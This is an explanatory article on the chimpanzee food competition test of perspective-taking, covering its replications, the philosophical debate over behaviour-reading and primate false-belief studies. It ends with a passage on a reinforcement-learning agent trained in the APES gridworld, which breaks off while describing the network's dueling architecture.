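# Chimpanzee food competition tests rebuilt for reinforcement-learning agents

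## What is the food competition test, and what did chimpanzees do in it?

In the food competition test, an experiment in animal psychology, two chimpanzees compete for food in a room between their cages. The stronger animal, called the dominant, gets any food that both go for. The experimenter arranges the room so that the weaker one, called the subordinate, can see a piece of food that the dominant cannot. If the subordinate heads for that piece, it may have worked out what its rival sees. Brian Hare and three colleagues published the test in 2000, and other researchers have since run versions of it on several species of monkey. Artificial intelligence researchers have also rebuilt it in simulated worlds, with trained computer programs in place of the apes.

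The question behind the test dates from 1978, when the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) still began their review of the field with that question. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as seeing, knowing and believing, to others and to predict their behaviour from them. For example, a woman who watches her neighbour stop at his front door and pat his pockets supposes that he wants his keys and doesn't know where they are. She can't observe these mental states, but she can guess from them that he will go back and search the car.

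Seeing is the simplest of these states to test, and the developmental psychologist John Flavell divided the understanding of it into two levels. Level 1 perspective-taking is working out whether another individual can see something. For example, a child at breakfast knows that the cereal box blocks her father's view of the spoon. Level 2 is working out how something looks to another individual. The child might know that the 6 she has drawn looks like a 9 to her father across the table. The food competition test is about Level 1.

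Chimpanzees had done badly in earlier laboratory tests of this kind. Given two people to beg from, they preferred one who faced them to one who had turned her back, but they begged as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from one without. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) suspected that the problem lay in the tests, because chimpanzees compete with their groupmates for nearly everything they value and a human who helpfully offers food is strange to them. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) recall that almost all the failures came from tests of cooperative communication with humans, while many of the suggestive observations from the wild involved competition between chimpanzees, and that this pattern prompted the new design. Call (2001) credits Emil Menzel with the first competitive tests, in which a subordinate learned not to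 take hidden food while a dominant was around.

### The set-up of 2000 and the reasons for it

Hare, Call and colleagues used the new design in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (a conspecific is a member of the same species). The test used three rooms in a row. The dominant waited at one end and the subordinate at the other, and each end room had a sliding door into the middle one. While an experimenter set out the food, the doors were open slightly at the bottom, so each ape could look in and see the other looking. Then the doors opened fully. Because the apes faced each other, an opaque barrier of about 20 by 25 centimetres was enough to hide a piece of food from one of them and leave it in plain view of the other.

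Before these tests, the researchers had to establish which ape in each pair was dominant. They put a single piece of food midway between the two apes, let both in and noted which one got it. In *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) followed the procedure closely and accepted a pair only if the same ape won at least three quarters of these contests. The test needs one ape to be clearly dominant, because a subordinate that can compete for the food has little reason to care what the other ape sees. In the 2000 experiments, the dominants took almost all the food that they could see and easily reach, so subordinates had little chance of getting food the dominant could see.

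The middle room held two pieces of food, each the same distance from both apes' doors. In the most important condition, one piece lay in the open and the other on the subordinate's side of a barrier. In one comparison condition both pieces lay in the open, and in the other both lay behind barriers. Using two pieces gave the subordinate a choice. Hunger or boldness may make an animal set off more often, but hunger gives it no reason to prefer the hidden piece.

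The head start is important because, if both apes enter together, a subordinate can succeed without knowing what its rival sees. The dominant goes for the piece it can see, so the subordinate can watch where it goes and take the other, hidden piece. *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000) therefore includes trials in which the subordinate entered slightly early and had to choose before the dominant came in. On some trials the dominant's door was also shut, so the subordinate could not watch the dominant.

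In monkeys, the result can depend on whether the subordinate gets a head start. Hare, Addessi and colleagues (2003), in *Do capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella, know what conspecifics do and do not see?*, ran the test on eleven capuchins. When both animals entered together, subordinates took 76.3% of the hidden pieces and 2.7% of the visible ones, as they might if they knew what the rival could see. With a head start, they no longer went for the hidden food first. Canteloup and colleagues (2016), in *Do Tonkean macaques (Macaca tonkeana) perceive what conspecifics do and do not see?*, tested 21 pairs. Subordinate macaques moved first towards the hidden food even with a head start, though the researchers did not rule out that the monkeys were reading the rival's behaviour.

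The chimpanzees kept their preference for the hidden piece as well. Twenty-seven pairs took part, with nine animals in the subordinate's role. The pairs came from a pool of ten animals according to Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli, or eleven according to Hare's own later count. Subordinates approached the hidden piece first more often than the visible one, whether or not they had a head start, and they ended up with more of the hidden food. They were also more willing to set off when more pieces were behind barriers. When the dominant could see both pieces and the subordinate only one, dominants tended to take the piece both could see first, which is a sensible order for an animal that hopes to get both.

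Two controls tested simpler explanations. A dominant that stares at a piece of food might frighten the subordinate away from it, even if the subordinate understands nothing about sight. So the team hid food where only the dominant could see it and let the subordinate choose between the two barriers. Subordinates chose at random, which suggests that the dominant's behaviour was neither drawing them to a place nor driving them away. The other control used a transparent barrier, which obstructs the dominant and gives the subordinate an object to feed beside, just as an opaque one does, but hides nothing. An ape that simply likes to eat next to objects, or that treats any barrier as an obstacle to its rival, should favour food behind the transparent barrier. Hare and colleagues concluded that the subordinates knew a transparent barrier does not block another's view.

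### From what the rival sees to what it has seen

In 2001 the researchers tested whether subordinates took account of what the dominant had seen earlier. The food always lay on the subordinate's side of one of two cloth barriers, out of the dominant's sight. At the moment of choice, every condition looked the same, with two barriers, one piece of food, and a closed door opposite. The conditions differed only in what the dominant had seen before then. An uninformed dominant had been behind a closed door while the experimenter hid the food. A misinformed dominant had watched the experimenter hide the food, but then its door closed and the experimenter moved the food to the other barrier. Each condition had its own control, in which the dominant watched everything, including any move. The subordinate always saw the whole procedure and could see whether the dominant was watching.

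Twelve chimpanzees at the Yerkes primate centre formed 33 pairs, and nine of them served as subordinates. Each pair had four trials in each condition. The experimenters kept the dominant's door shut until the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle room, so that the subordinate could not react to its rival. They also mixed in trials where the food was in the open and the subordinate had no head start, so that subordinates could not count on reaching the food first.

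Subordinates got more food when the dominant was uninformed than when it was informed, and more when it was misinformed than in the matching informed control. In each comparison, eight subordinates had scores that differed between conditions, and all eight did better against the uninformed or misinformed dominant. On some trials with an informed dominant, the subordinate stayed in its own cage for the full 30 seconds and stared across at the closed door. Performance did not change measurably over the four sessions, so the apes probably did not learn this behavior during the experiment. Dominants failed to approach on 11% of experimental trials and 7.6% of control trials, a difference too small to suggest that ignorant dominants were easier opponents.

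The misinformed condition also answers the concern that subordinates might simply have been less intimidated in the uninformed condition, where they never saw the dominant's face during the hiding. A misinformed dominant had watched the first hiding, just as its informed control had, yet subordinates still got more food when competing against it than against the informed dominant. The result for approaches was weaker. Of the seven subordinates that differed between the two conditions, six held back more against the informed dominant, which was not statistically significant.

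In a second experiment, eight subordinates each saw food being hidden and saw a dominant watching. During a 90-second delay, the experimenters either left that dominant in place or replaced it with another that had not seen the hiding. They then raised the door briefly so the subordinate could see which dominant it now faced. Subordinates got more food when they faced the newcomer. To treat the two rivals differently, they had to connect the hiding with the individual who saw it, because the hiding was the same in both cases and a rule such as "avoid food if the door was open when it went down" would not have distinguished them.

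The third experiment brought back the two pieces of food, one that the dominant had seen being hidden and one that it had not, but subordinates showed no reliable preference between them. Hare and colleagues attribute this to the way the dominants competed. Eight of the ten had started shadowing, which means following the subordinate to whichever barrier it approached, and shadowing occurred on 34% of all trials. When a dominant does this, what it saw earlier makes no difference to which piece is safe. The researchers also acknowledge that two hiding events may be too much for a chimpanzee to keep track of. These explanations are reasonable, but they leave the 2001 evidence resting on subordinates' decisions to go for the food or not, without the choice between two pieces that made the original test so clean.

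A misinformed dominant holds a false belief, because it thinks the food is still in its old place. Suppose a boy leaves his chocolate in a drawer and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a cupboard. Someone who understands false belief expects him to look in the drawer when he comes back, whereas someone who doesn't will expect him to go to the cupboard. The subordinates' success against misinformed dominants does not show that they understand false belief, because they need only register that the dominant has not seen the food in its present place. Hare and colleagues claimed Level 1 but not Level 2. They suggest that the subordinate may "rewind the tape" and act as though the dominant were watching the food being hidden now. In 2008, Call and Tomasello still found no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs.

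### The replications that failed

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli ran eight experiments on seven adult chimpanzees in Louisiana. Their main complaint about the 2000 study was how it measured the subordinate's choices. It had scored both what the subordinate approached first and what it held at the end, but only the first approach can bear on perspective-taking. If the dominant takes the visible piece, only the hidden one remains, and the subordinate will end up with it whatever it wanted. The original team's two experimenters had also judged the first approach by agreeing on it after each trial, with no video to check against. In Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli's experiments, the chimpanzees often walked straight over a piece of food on the way to the rival's door. The two researchers therefore scored the first reach and the first touch, and had a second observer check the reaches from recordings.

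In their first close copy of the barrier test, subordinates again got more hidden than visible food, but their first reaches showed no such bias. The researchers then changed the procedure to give the effect a better chance of appearing. Dominants had begun to look behind the barriers as soon as they entered, which defeated the purpose of hiding food there, so the apes were given sessions in which the barriers concealed nothing. In another version, the subordinate reached through a hole in a transparent door, safe from its rival, and now responded on 97% of trials. The table shows how many pairs had a subordinate whose first reaches favored hidden food, and how many had one whose first reaches favored visible food, for every experiment that offered food both behind an opaque barrier and in the open.

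| Version of the test in Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli | Leaned to hidden food | Leaned to visible food | No lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the original | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Better barriers, dominants retrained | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Subordinate reaches through a door | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Flat screen | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Flat screen, repeated | 3 | 3 | 14 |

That comes to 28 leans towards the hidden food and 24 towards the visible, with much the same animals in every row.

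The flat-screen experiments also tested a rival explanation called peripheral feeding. Low-ranking chimpanzees usually eat along walls and away from the centre, so they might favour food beside a barrier even when the barrier doesn't hide it. When the experimenters turned the screen sideways, so that both apes could see the food next to it, ten pairs showed a preference for that food and four a preference against it. This preference was slightly stronger than the one for fully hidden food, but it faded when they repeated the experiment. The last test used one piece of food and measured how long subordinates took to move it. The times did not differ reliably whether the food was behind an opaque barrier, behind a clear one, beside a screen or in the open. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli concluded that their results supported neither explanation.

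It is hard to say how much this weakens the original findings. The subordinates' data came from only six animals, so the experiments could have missed a modest preference. None of the eight experiments repeated the 2001 design, in which the food lay behind a barrier in every condition. A preference for feeding beside objects therefore cannot explain why subordinates in that study distinguished between informed and uninformed rivals. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli grant that one could make this argument. Their arena was also smaller, at 2.6 by 1.8 metres compared with the original 3 by 3. They placed the pieces of food 1.25 metres apart, closer together than in the original barrier test, because an early draft of the 2000 paper had given the wrong distance.

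Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2007) addressed that last difference in their reply. They found that subordinates preferred the hidden piece in some arrangements of the space but not in others, and proposed that spacing matters because it changes how intense the competition is. In a cramped arena, a dominant that has taken one piece is only a step or two from the other, so the subordinate may do better by grabbing whatever it can, or by waiting, than by working out which piece the dominant can't see. If so, the Louisiana apes may have had the ability but no reason to use it. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli had anticipated this explanation and thought it weak, because the 2000 study had reported its effect in one experiment with the food only 50 centimetres apart. But that experiment hid the food behind a wall that also made it harder for the dominant to reach, so it is poor evidence that subordinates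 respond to what the dominant can see, at any distance. The spacing explanation fits both sets of results. It also makes failures in this test difficult to interpret, because an ape that ignores what its rival sees may just be following a better strategy for that space.

### Terms for the simulated versions

The programs that replace the apes are neural networks, which are large systems of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a picture of a room, into an output, such as a movement. Training changes those numbers little by little until the outputs improve, and there are two main ways to do it here.

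In supervised learning, each training example comes with the correct answer. To train a network to recognise chimpanzees, researchers show it thousands of photographs labelled "chimpanzee" or "not chimpanzee" and, after each error, adjust its weights to make the right label more likely. The same method works for predicting behaviour if each example pairs a scene with what someone in it did next.

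Reinforcement learning has no answer sheet. An agent, meaning the program that acts, learns by trial and error from a score. Take a simulated mouse in a maze. The state is the situation at a given moment: where the mouse, the walls and the cheese are. An action is one of the things it can do next, such as a step to the north. The reward is a number that arrives after each action, say 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for anything else. The policy is the rule that links states to actions, usually by giving each action a probability, and it is the policy that training changes. What training tries to increase is the total reward over time, and most methods count later rewards for less:

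G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ is the reward after the second, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, cheese that the mouse reaches on its third step is worth 0.81, so a policy that takes longer to get there scores lower than one that goes straight to it. The formula has no term for how the mouse finds the cheese, so a policy can rely on any habit that raises the score.

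Reinforcement-learning agents often train in a gridworld, a simple environment made of square cells, like a chessboard. Each agent occupies one cell and moves one cell at a time. For example, a five-by-five gridworld might have a wall across the middle row, with food on one side and an agent on the other. The agent must find its way around the wall to reach the food.

An agent that receives the whole board as input observes the full state. Under partial observability, it receives only part of the state, as a card player sees her own hand but not her opponent's. On the five-by-five board, an agent that sees only the cells in its line of sight cannot see the food behind the wall. If it saw the food before walking round a corner, it needs memory to act on what it saw, because the food is no longer in view.

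## Does passing the test show that an animal represents what its rival sees?

A chimpanzee that ignores the food in the open and heads for the piece behind the barrier acts as if it knows what its rival can see. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli, whose own chimpanzees in Louisiana did not reliably do this, has an objection, known as the logical problem, that would hold even if they had. An animal can work out that its rival sees a banana only from things it can observe, such as which way the rival is facing and whether a wall stands between the rival and the banana. But the animal could also respond to those cues directly, without thinking about what the rival sees.

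### The logical problem

The argument has four steps.

1. A subordinate that reads minds has to infer what the dominant sees from visibility cues, such as the direction of its gaze and the position of the barriers.
2. So whenever it concludes that the dominant sees a piece of food, some set of cues has led it to that conclusion.
3. A subordinate with no notion of seeing could connect the same cues to the same action, through learning or by instinct.
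4. The two animals would then make the same choices, so an experimenter who records only choices can't tell which kind of animal is in the room.

The two hypotheses can be written as chains:

Mind-reading: visibility cue → the dominant sees that food → avoid that food

Behaviour-reading: visibility cue → avoid that food

*Snipping or Editing?*, an essay on the debate, describes the philosopher Elliott Sober's slightly more detailed versions of the two chains. In both, the dominant's behaviour leads the subordinate to form beliefs about that behaviour. The mind-reading subordinate then forms beliefs about the dominant's mind before it acts, while the behaviour-reading one acts without this step.

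Suppose the subordinate has a head start while the dominant peers under its door. One banana lies in the open, and another lies on the subordinate's side of a barrier. A mind-reading subordinate and a behaviour-reading one would both notice that nothing stands between the dominant's face and the first banana, and both would take the second. The mind-reader concludes that the dominant sees the first banana and will go for it, whereas the behaviour-reader follows a rule to avoid food on a clear line from a dominant's face.

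The controls in the original experiments exclude many simple rules, but a critic can always extend a rule to fit them. If subordinates treat a transparent barrier differently from an opaque one, the critic can count a line through glass as clear. If they do better against a misinformed dominant, the critic can add that dominants go to wherever the food was when they last had a clear line to it. The extended rule takes account of the past but still refers only to positions and movements. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Robert Lurz argues in *Mindreading Animals* that a matching behaviour-reading explanation exists for every method then in use with apes, monkeys, dolphins and birds of the crow family.

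Povinelli and his colleague Jennifer Vonk also suggest in *Chimpanzee minds* that most researchers are comfortable granting chimpanzees a theory of mind by default because people routinely explain one another's behaviour by mental states. This suspicion is reasonable, but it is about the researchers and leaves open what the chimpanzee is doing.

### Which explanation is simpler?

When both explanations predict the same behaviour, Sober suggests that simplicity favours behaviour-reading, because its chain has one link fewer. But this counts the links for only one cue and one action, and a real animal has to cope with many of both.

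Suppose a chimpanzee can take the food, wait or approach by another route, and its choice depends on four cues: an opaque barrier, a closed door, a rival with its back turned, and a rival that arrived after the food was hidden. If it connects each cue to each action separately, it needs twelve links, but it needs only seven if all four cues feed a single internal state that guides all three actions. The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed looking for an "intervening variable" of this kind. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* presents his proposal as the closest thing to a criterion that both sides of the debate could accept.

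An intervening variable would explain why an animal copes with a new cue as soon as it learns what that cue does to a rival's view. But the variable might stand for something physical, such as an unobstructed line between the rival's eyes and the food, rather than for seeing. An animal that kept track of such lines would do well with walls, doors and turned backs even if it had no idea that its rival experiences anything. So Whiten's criterion can distinguish a flexible animal from one with a list of separate habits, but it can't show on its own that the flexible animal is thinking about minds.

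Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, also defends the experiments, arguing that the logical problem depends on too simple a view of evidence, on which data support any hypothesis they fit. In her view, data support a hypothesis only if they also come from a severe test, one that could show the hypothesis to be false if it is. The food competition test could have counted against mind-reading, because the subordinates might have chosen at random. It could not have counted against behaviour-reading in the same way, because a critic could have found a rule to fit random choices too.

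This is a good answer to a critic who writes the rule after seeing the results, but it is less convincing against one who states the rule beforehand. A chimpanzee that followed that rule would pass the test without reading minds. To make progress against the second critic, researchers need a situation in which following the rule and reading minds would produce different behavior.

### Testing on cases held back from training

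Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence*, proposed a three-stage protocol. The first two stages give the subject experience of the task, and the third presents it with new kinds of cases.

In a food competition with several boxes, for example, the subordinate might first search alone and learn that a banana is in one box and a carrot in another. In the second stage, it would compete with a dominant that watches all the hiding and always takes the banana, so it would learn to settle for the carrot. In the third stage, the dominant would miss something for the first time. It might see the experimenter put the banana in the first box, but not see her move it to the fourth. The dominant would then go to the first box, leaving the banana free. A subordinate that has only learned to take the carrot when a dominant is present would take the carrot again, but one that represents what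 the dominant has seen can take the banana, although nothing in the earlier stages rewarded it for doing so.

The third stage therefore controls for rules that the subject learns during the experiment. The first few trials are the most informative, because an animal that gets the banana once may repeat what worked. The protocol can't control for what the animal learned earlier in life. An adult chimpanzee has spent years watching others look for food, and it may have noticed that they return to the last place where they faced food. A neural network trained from random weights has no such past, so its results are easier to interpret.

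### The goggles test

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test meant to remove all useful behavioural cues. An animal first tries on two blindfolds, one with a red rim and one with a blue rim. Both look opaque from the outside, but the wearer can see through the red one. The animal then meets a rival wearing one of them. It can't see the rival's eyes, and it has never watched anyone else behave in either blindfold, so it has had no chance to learn a rule about how wearers act. If it treats a rival in red as able to see and a rival in blue as unable to see, it must be using its own experience of wearing them. Povinelli and Vonk, though sceptical, proposed a version of this test for chimpanzees.

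Chimpanzees have had mixed results. When they could beg from a person in a see-through visor or a person in an opaque one, they showed no preference for the one who could see. They did better in one of the two experiments in *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015). The chimpanzees first learned at close range whether they could see through an object. In the test, the object always looked opaque to them, and they had to judge whether a human experimenter could see through it. When the experimenter was competing with them for food, they tried to steal the food more from behind the screen they knew was opaque than from behind the one they had seen through. In the other experiment, which measured whether they followed the experimenter's gaze, their experience with the materials made no difference. This difference between the experiments fits the argument that chimpanzees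 show more of what they understand when they compete, but a skill that appears in only one of the tasks is harder to attribute to a general understanding of seeing.

Four years later, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues combined the goggles idea with a false-belief test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. They tested 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans). For about five minutes, an experimenter showed each ape objects and food beside a cloth barrier and then behind it. The cloth was see-through at close range for 24 apes and opaque for the other 23, but the two barriers looked the same from a distance.

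On a later day, after a short reminder of what the barrier was like, all the apes watched the same video. A person in an ape costume hid an object in one of two boxes while an actor looked on. While the actor was behind the barrier, the costumed figure moved the object to the other box, then took it out and left with it. The actor came back and reached towards the space between the boxes for six seconds. An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked during this time, because an ape that expects someone to search a box will often look at it in advance.

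An ape that knew the barrier to be opaque should expect the actor to search the first box, where he had last seen the object. An ape that had seen through the barrier should have no such expectation, because the actor would know that the object was gone. The researchers measured the bias in looking time with the score

(T − D) / (T + D)

where T is the time an ape spent looking at the first box and D is the time it spent looking at the second. For example, 1.5 seconds on the first box and half a second on the second gives a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means no preference.

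The apes with opaque experience looked significantly more towards the first box than the apes with see-through experience did (p = 0.033), and only the opaque group looked there more than chance would predict. But the comparison covered only 30 apes, 13 with opaque experience and 17 with see-through, and the groups did not differ significantly in which box they looked at first (p = 0.46). Kano and colleagues point out that recent studies rely mainly on total looking time because it gives more consistent results. Even so, a modest effect on one of two measures needs to be replicated before it can support a strong conclusion.

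The design answers some objections that Heyes raised against a similar experiment with 18-month-old infants. She suggested that infants who had worn a see-through blindfold might have been less distracted by it later, and so noticed more of what happened to the toy. The ape researchers measured how long their subjects looked at the barrier and the boxes during each part of the video and found no difference between the groups. Heyes also suspected that infants might recognise the blindfold's cloth from home, so the team used materials not usually present where the apes lived. Both groups saw the same video, so the actor's behaviour could not have caused the difference in their results.

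Lurz doubts that even a perfect result in the goggles test would rule out behaviour-reading. By looking through the cloth, an ape might learn that it leaves a line of gaze open, as a window does. The ape could then apply its old rule that people search for things where they last had a clear line of gaze to them. It would have learned about the cloth from its own experience without attributing any experience to the actor.

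This reply keeps the behaviour-reading explanation viable, but it requires a much more sophisticated behaviour-reader. The ape can't see from a distance that the barrier leaves a line open, because from there both barriers look opaque. It has to remember what it could see from close up, treat that as a fact about what the barrier does to anyone's gaze, and apply it to someone else. The "line of gaze" then plays nearly the same role that seeing plays in the mind-reading explanation, although Lurz's ape lacks any idea that the actor has a view of his own.

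His proposed remedy is to test whether an animal understands how things look to its rival, which is Level 2 perspective-taking. He argues that if mind-reading evolved to predict behaviour, it should be most useful where appearances mislead. For example, an experimenter could set out two equal pieces of banana, one behind a lens that makes it look larger from the dominant's side. The dominant has a clear line of sight to both, so a subordinate that goes only by lines of sight has no reason to expect it to prefer either piece. A subordinate that knows how the lens changes the view can expect the dominant to go for the piece that looks larger. This test is more demanding than the original, however, so an animal could fail it and still understand that others see things.

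Other species have taken tests on the same principle. Dogs failed theirs, judging by the title of *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*. The ravens study reports success without a visible rival. The birds had learned to look through a peephole into the next room. When they later heard sounds of another raven from that room, they guarded their hidden food if the peephole was open but not if it was shut. They could see no face or posture, so any rule they followed must have been about the peephole and what it lets a bird behind it do. A line-of-gaze rule could still explain this if ravens can apply one to a bird they only hear.

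### Fitting models to the primates' choices

Another way to test the explanations is to compare how often each one predicts the right choice with how often animals make it. Daniel Horschler and colleagues did this in *Multiple representational theories explain non-human primate perspective-taking*. They turned competing theories of how primates understand seeing into computer models, ran the models on a range of published experiments, and compared the results with what the primates had done. Several theories that involved mental states, including a human-like one, could account for the data. The simpler theories without mental states could not.

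In a fuller analysis in 2023, Horschler, Marlene Berke, Laurie Santos and Julian Jara-Ettinger compared seven models and examined effect sizes more closely. The most human-like models got the direction of every result right, but they predicted much stronger preferences than primates show. Models of intermediate complexity fitted best. The human-like models could also fit if they assumed that the animals used their human-like understanding only about a third of the time.

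A made-up example shows why occasional use would help. Suppose that an animal with a full understanding of seeing chooses the hidden food 95% of the time when it uses that understanding, and guesses between two pieces the rest of the time. If it uses its understanding on a third of trials, it will choose the hidden food on about 65% of them:

⅓ × 0.95 + ⅔ × 0.50 = 0.65

An animal with a simpler and less reliable grasp of what rivals see might also choose the hidden food 65% of the time, with the same chance of success on every trial. The average across trials doesn't distinguish these two animals. To do that, we would need to know whether the successes cluster, for instance on trials where the competition is fierce or the animal is paying attention.

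The modelling counts against only the particular non-mental theories that the team wrote down, so it also leaves the logical problem unsolved. A critic could write another non-mental theory whose rule responds to the same cues in the same way as one of the successful models, and it would predict the same choices. The modelling does provide evidence against the view that primates always reason about seeing as people do, because such primates ought to have done better in these experiments.

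### What primates expect of a rival who is wrong

One theory is that nonhuman primates, unlike people, can represent knowledge but not false belief. On this theory, a monkey can represent that someone knows where an apple is, but if the apple then moves without that person seeing it, the monkey can't represent where the person thinks it is.

In *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks*, Royka, Horschler and colleagues (2024) asked what monkeys expect a person with a false belief to do. Earlier experiments had found that monkeys look equally long whether the person reaches into the box where he last saw the food or the box where it really is. Animals tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so equal looking suggests that neither reach was surprising. The monkeys might think both reaches are possible, or they might have no expectation at all.

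To separate these possibilities, the team added a third box that never held the apple and tested free-ranging rhesus macaques on Cayo Santiago. A monkey that expects a reach into one of the other two boxes should be surprised by a reach into the third. Each monkey watched a person see an apple move from one box to another. A screen then blocked the person's view while the apple moved back. When the screen came down, the person reached into the box where he had last seen the apple, the box where it was now, or the third box.

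In the first study, 148 monkeys looked about equally long at all three reaches. But the person had stared at the third box while the apple moved, so the monkeys might have thought he was interested in it. In the second study, with 121 monkeys, the person first saw that the third box was empty, and the screen then hid him completely during the apple's return. The monkeys still showed no surprise when he reached into the empty box. In the third study, with 150 monkeys, the person watched every move, and the monkeys looked longer when he reached into either wrong box than when he reached into the right one.

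Royka and colleagues conclude that monkeys may drop their whole representation of what someone knows once the scene changes without that person seeing it. That would explain why the monkeys did not expect the person to avoid a box he had just seen was empty. The third study makes general confusion a less likely explanation, although it had no screen, so the monkeys had less to follow. Rhesus macaques are also not apes, and the apes in the goggles experiment did look towards where a mistaken actor might search. The researchers suggest that something in an ape's mind may direct its attention there without being a prediction the ape can act on. Either this or a real difference between apes and monkeys would reconcile the two sets of results.

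Royka and colleagues note that having no expectation may serve an animal better than a confident mistake, such as expecting everyone to know where the food really is. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2025) argue that agents with limited resources should track knowledge before belief. Knowledge can be much simpler to track. If food is in one of five boxes, an animal has to tell apart only ten situations to track where the food is and whether its rival knows. To track where the food is and where the rival thinks it is, the animal has to tell apart thirty, because for each location the rival may have any of the five boxes in mind or none of them.

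In the food competition test, a subordinate can do well against both uninformed and misinformed dominants by tracking only what they know. To test whether it represents a false belief, an experimenter needs a case where the two rivals call for different choices. For example, a second piece of food might lie where the misinformed dominant expects the first. The subordinate should avoid that place if its rival is misinformed, but has no special reason to if its rival saw nothing.

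## What did a reinforcement-learning agent learn when given the test?

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, trained a neural network to take the subordinate's place in a simulated food competition. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they report that their best agent took the food in about 93% of the cases where its rival could not see it and kept away in about 99% of the cases where the rival could. The simulated room had no barriers, so an agent could get every case right by comparing two positions on the grid. The researchers do not claim that their agent worked out its rival's point of view.

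In *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, Aru and Vicente (2018), two members of the group, explain why they chose this test. The classic tests of theory of mind in humans depend on language and on general mental skills such as self-control. The food competition test needs no words, and it has a clear goal, getting food, which a programmer can turn directly into a reward.

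### A simulated room for artificial apes

Labash, Tampuu and colleagues began by writing the Artificial Primate Environment Simulator, which builds gridworlds for reinforcement learning (*APES*, 2018). A researcher sets the size of the grid, adds agents, food and obstacles, and gives each of them a table of probabilities for its starting position. The simulator runs in episodes, each of which is one round of the task from a fresh arrangement. At each time step, the simulator sends each agent an observation and a reward, and the agent sends back an action.

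APES gave researchers more control over what agents see than similar programs of the time. It calculates each agent's field of view with an algorithm called shadow-casting, which treats obstacles as if they cast shadows away from the agent and hides the cells in shadow. Walls block movement and sight, while water blocks only movement. Researchers could therefore use walls to recreate the opaque barrier from the original chimpanzee experiments and water to recreate the transparent barrier that served as a control, although the 2020 experiment used neither obstacle.

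APES can describe the room to an agent in two ways. Allocentric coding gives positions on a fixed map, like the view from a camera in the ceiling. When the agent walks north, its marker moves up the map and everything else stays where it is. Egocentric coding gives positions relative to the agent, which always occupies the same place in the picture. When the agent turns left, the room rotates to the right around it.

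Animals perceive the world egocentrically, from their own position, but brain structures such as the hippocampus turn that view into something like a map. The Tartu group suspected that a map would help with perspective-taking, because working out what a rival sees requires setting aside one's own position and considering where the rival is relative to the food.

### A rival that only looks

The room in the 2020 experiment contained a subordinate, a dominant and one piece of food. The subordinate started somewhere in the leftmost column, facing east. The dominant and the food started in different cells of the same five-by-five area, and the dominant faced north, south, east or west. Both agents could see far and had a 180-degree field of view, so each could see everything in front of it and nothing behind.

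Only the subordinate learned. The dominant was the simplest kind of scripted opponent and never went for the food or chased the subordinate. It affected the reward only through its field of view, which the simulator checked when the subordinate reached the food. If the dominant could see the food at that moment, the subordinate lost 1000 points, representing the punishment a real dominant might deliver. Otherwise, it gained 1000 points. The subordinate also lost 0.1 points at every time step, and the episode ended when it ate or after 100 steps.

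To show what these rewards encourage, the table gives the average reward for four ways of behaving, with the last one based on the success rates of the best trained agent. The averages are calculated as if the food were safe in half of the episodes and watched in the other half, and they leave out the small penalty per step. They are an illustration and do not come from the article.

| Behaviour | Average when safe | Average when watched | Overall average |
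|---|---|---|---|
| Always eats | +1000 | −1000 | 0 |
| Never eats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plays perfectly | +1000 | 0 | +500 |
| Best trained agent | +933.8 | −7 | +463.4 |

An agent therefore gains nothing from always being bold or always being cautious. It has to treat safe and watched food differently, and the reward encourages any method of doing so. The trained agent scores 36.6 points below perfect play, and it loses 33.1 of those points by failing to take safe food. The penalty for each step changes these figures only slightly, since an agent that waits out a whole episode loses 10 points.

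### How the network chooses a move

The network received the room as maps of zeros and ones. One had a 1 in the dominant's cell, another had a 1 in the food's cell, and a third marked the cells the subordinate could currently see, so the network could distinguish an empty cell from an unseen one. With allocentric coding, a fourth map showed the subordinate's position.

The network received the direction the dominant was facing as a separate four-digit code, with a 1 in the place for that direction. In allocentric coding, the four directions were north, south, east and west. In egocentric coding, they were towards the subordinate, the same way as the subordinate, to its left and to its right. This made the task much easier than the apes' task. A chimpanzee has to work out which way its rival is looking from the rival's head and body, whereas the network received this information directly whenever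 the dominant was in view.

The maps first passed through a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across each map to pick out local patterns. Two ordinary layers of 32 units each then combined its output with the codes for direction, and a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer of 128 cells carried information from one time step to the next. The subordinate needed this memory because it turned to face whichever way it moved, so the dominant or the food could drop out of its view.

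The network output a Q-value for each of five actions (four moves and staying still). A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The agent took the action with the highest Q-value, except when it acted at random during training to explore. It always acted at random at first, but only one time in ten by three quarters of the way through training.

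To calculate Q-values, the group used a design that Ziyu Wang and colleagues had introduced in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). A dueling network estimates two things separately, how good the situation is and how much better or worse each action is than the others. It then combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + [A(s, a) − max A(s, a′)]

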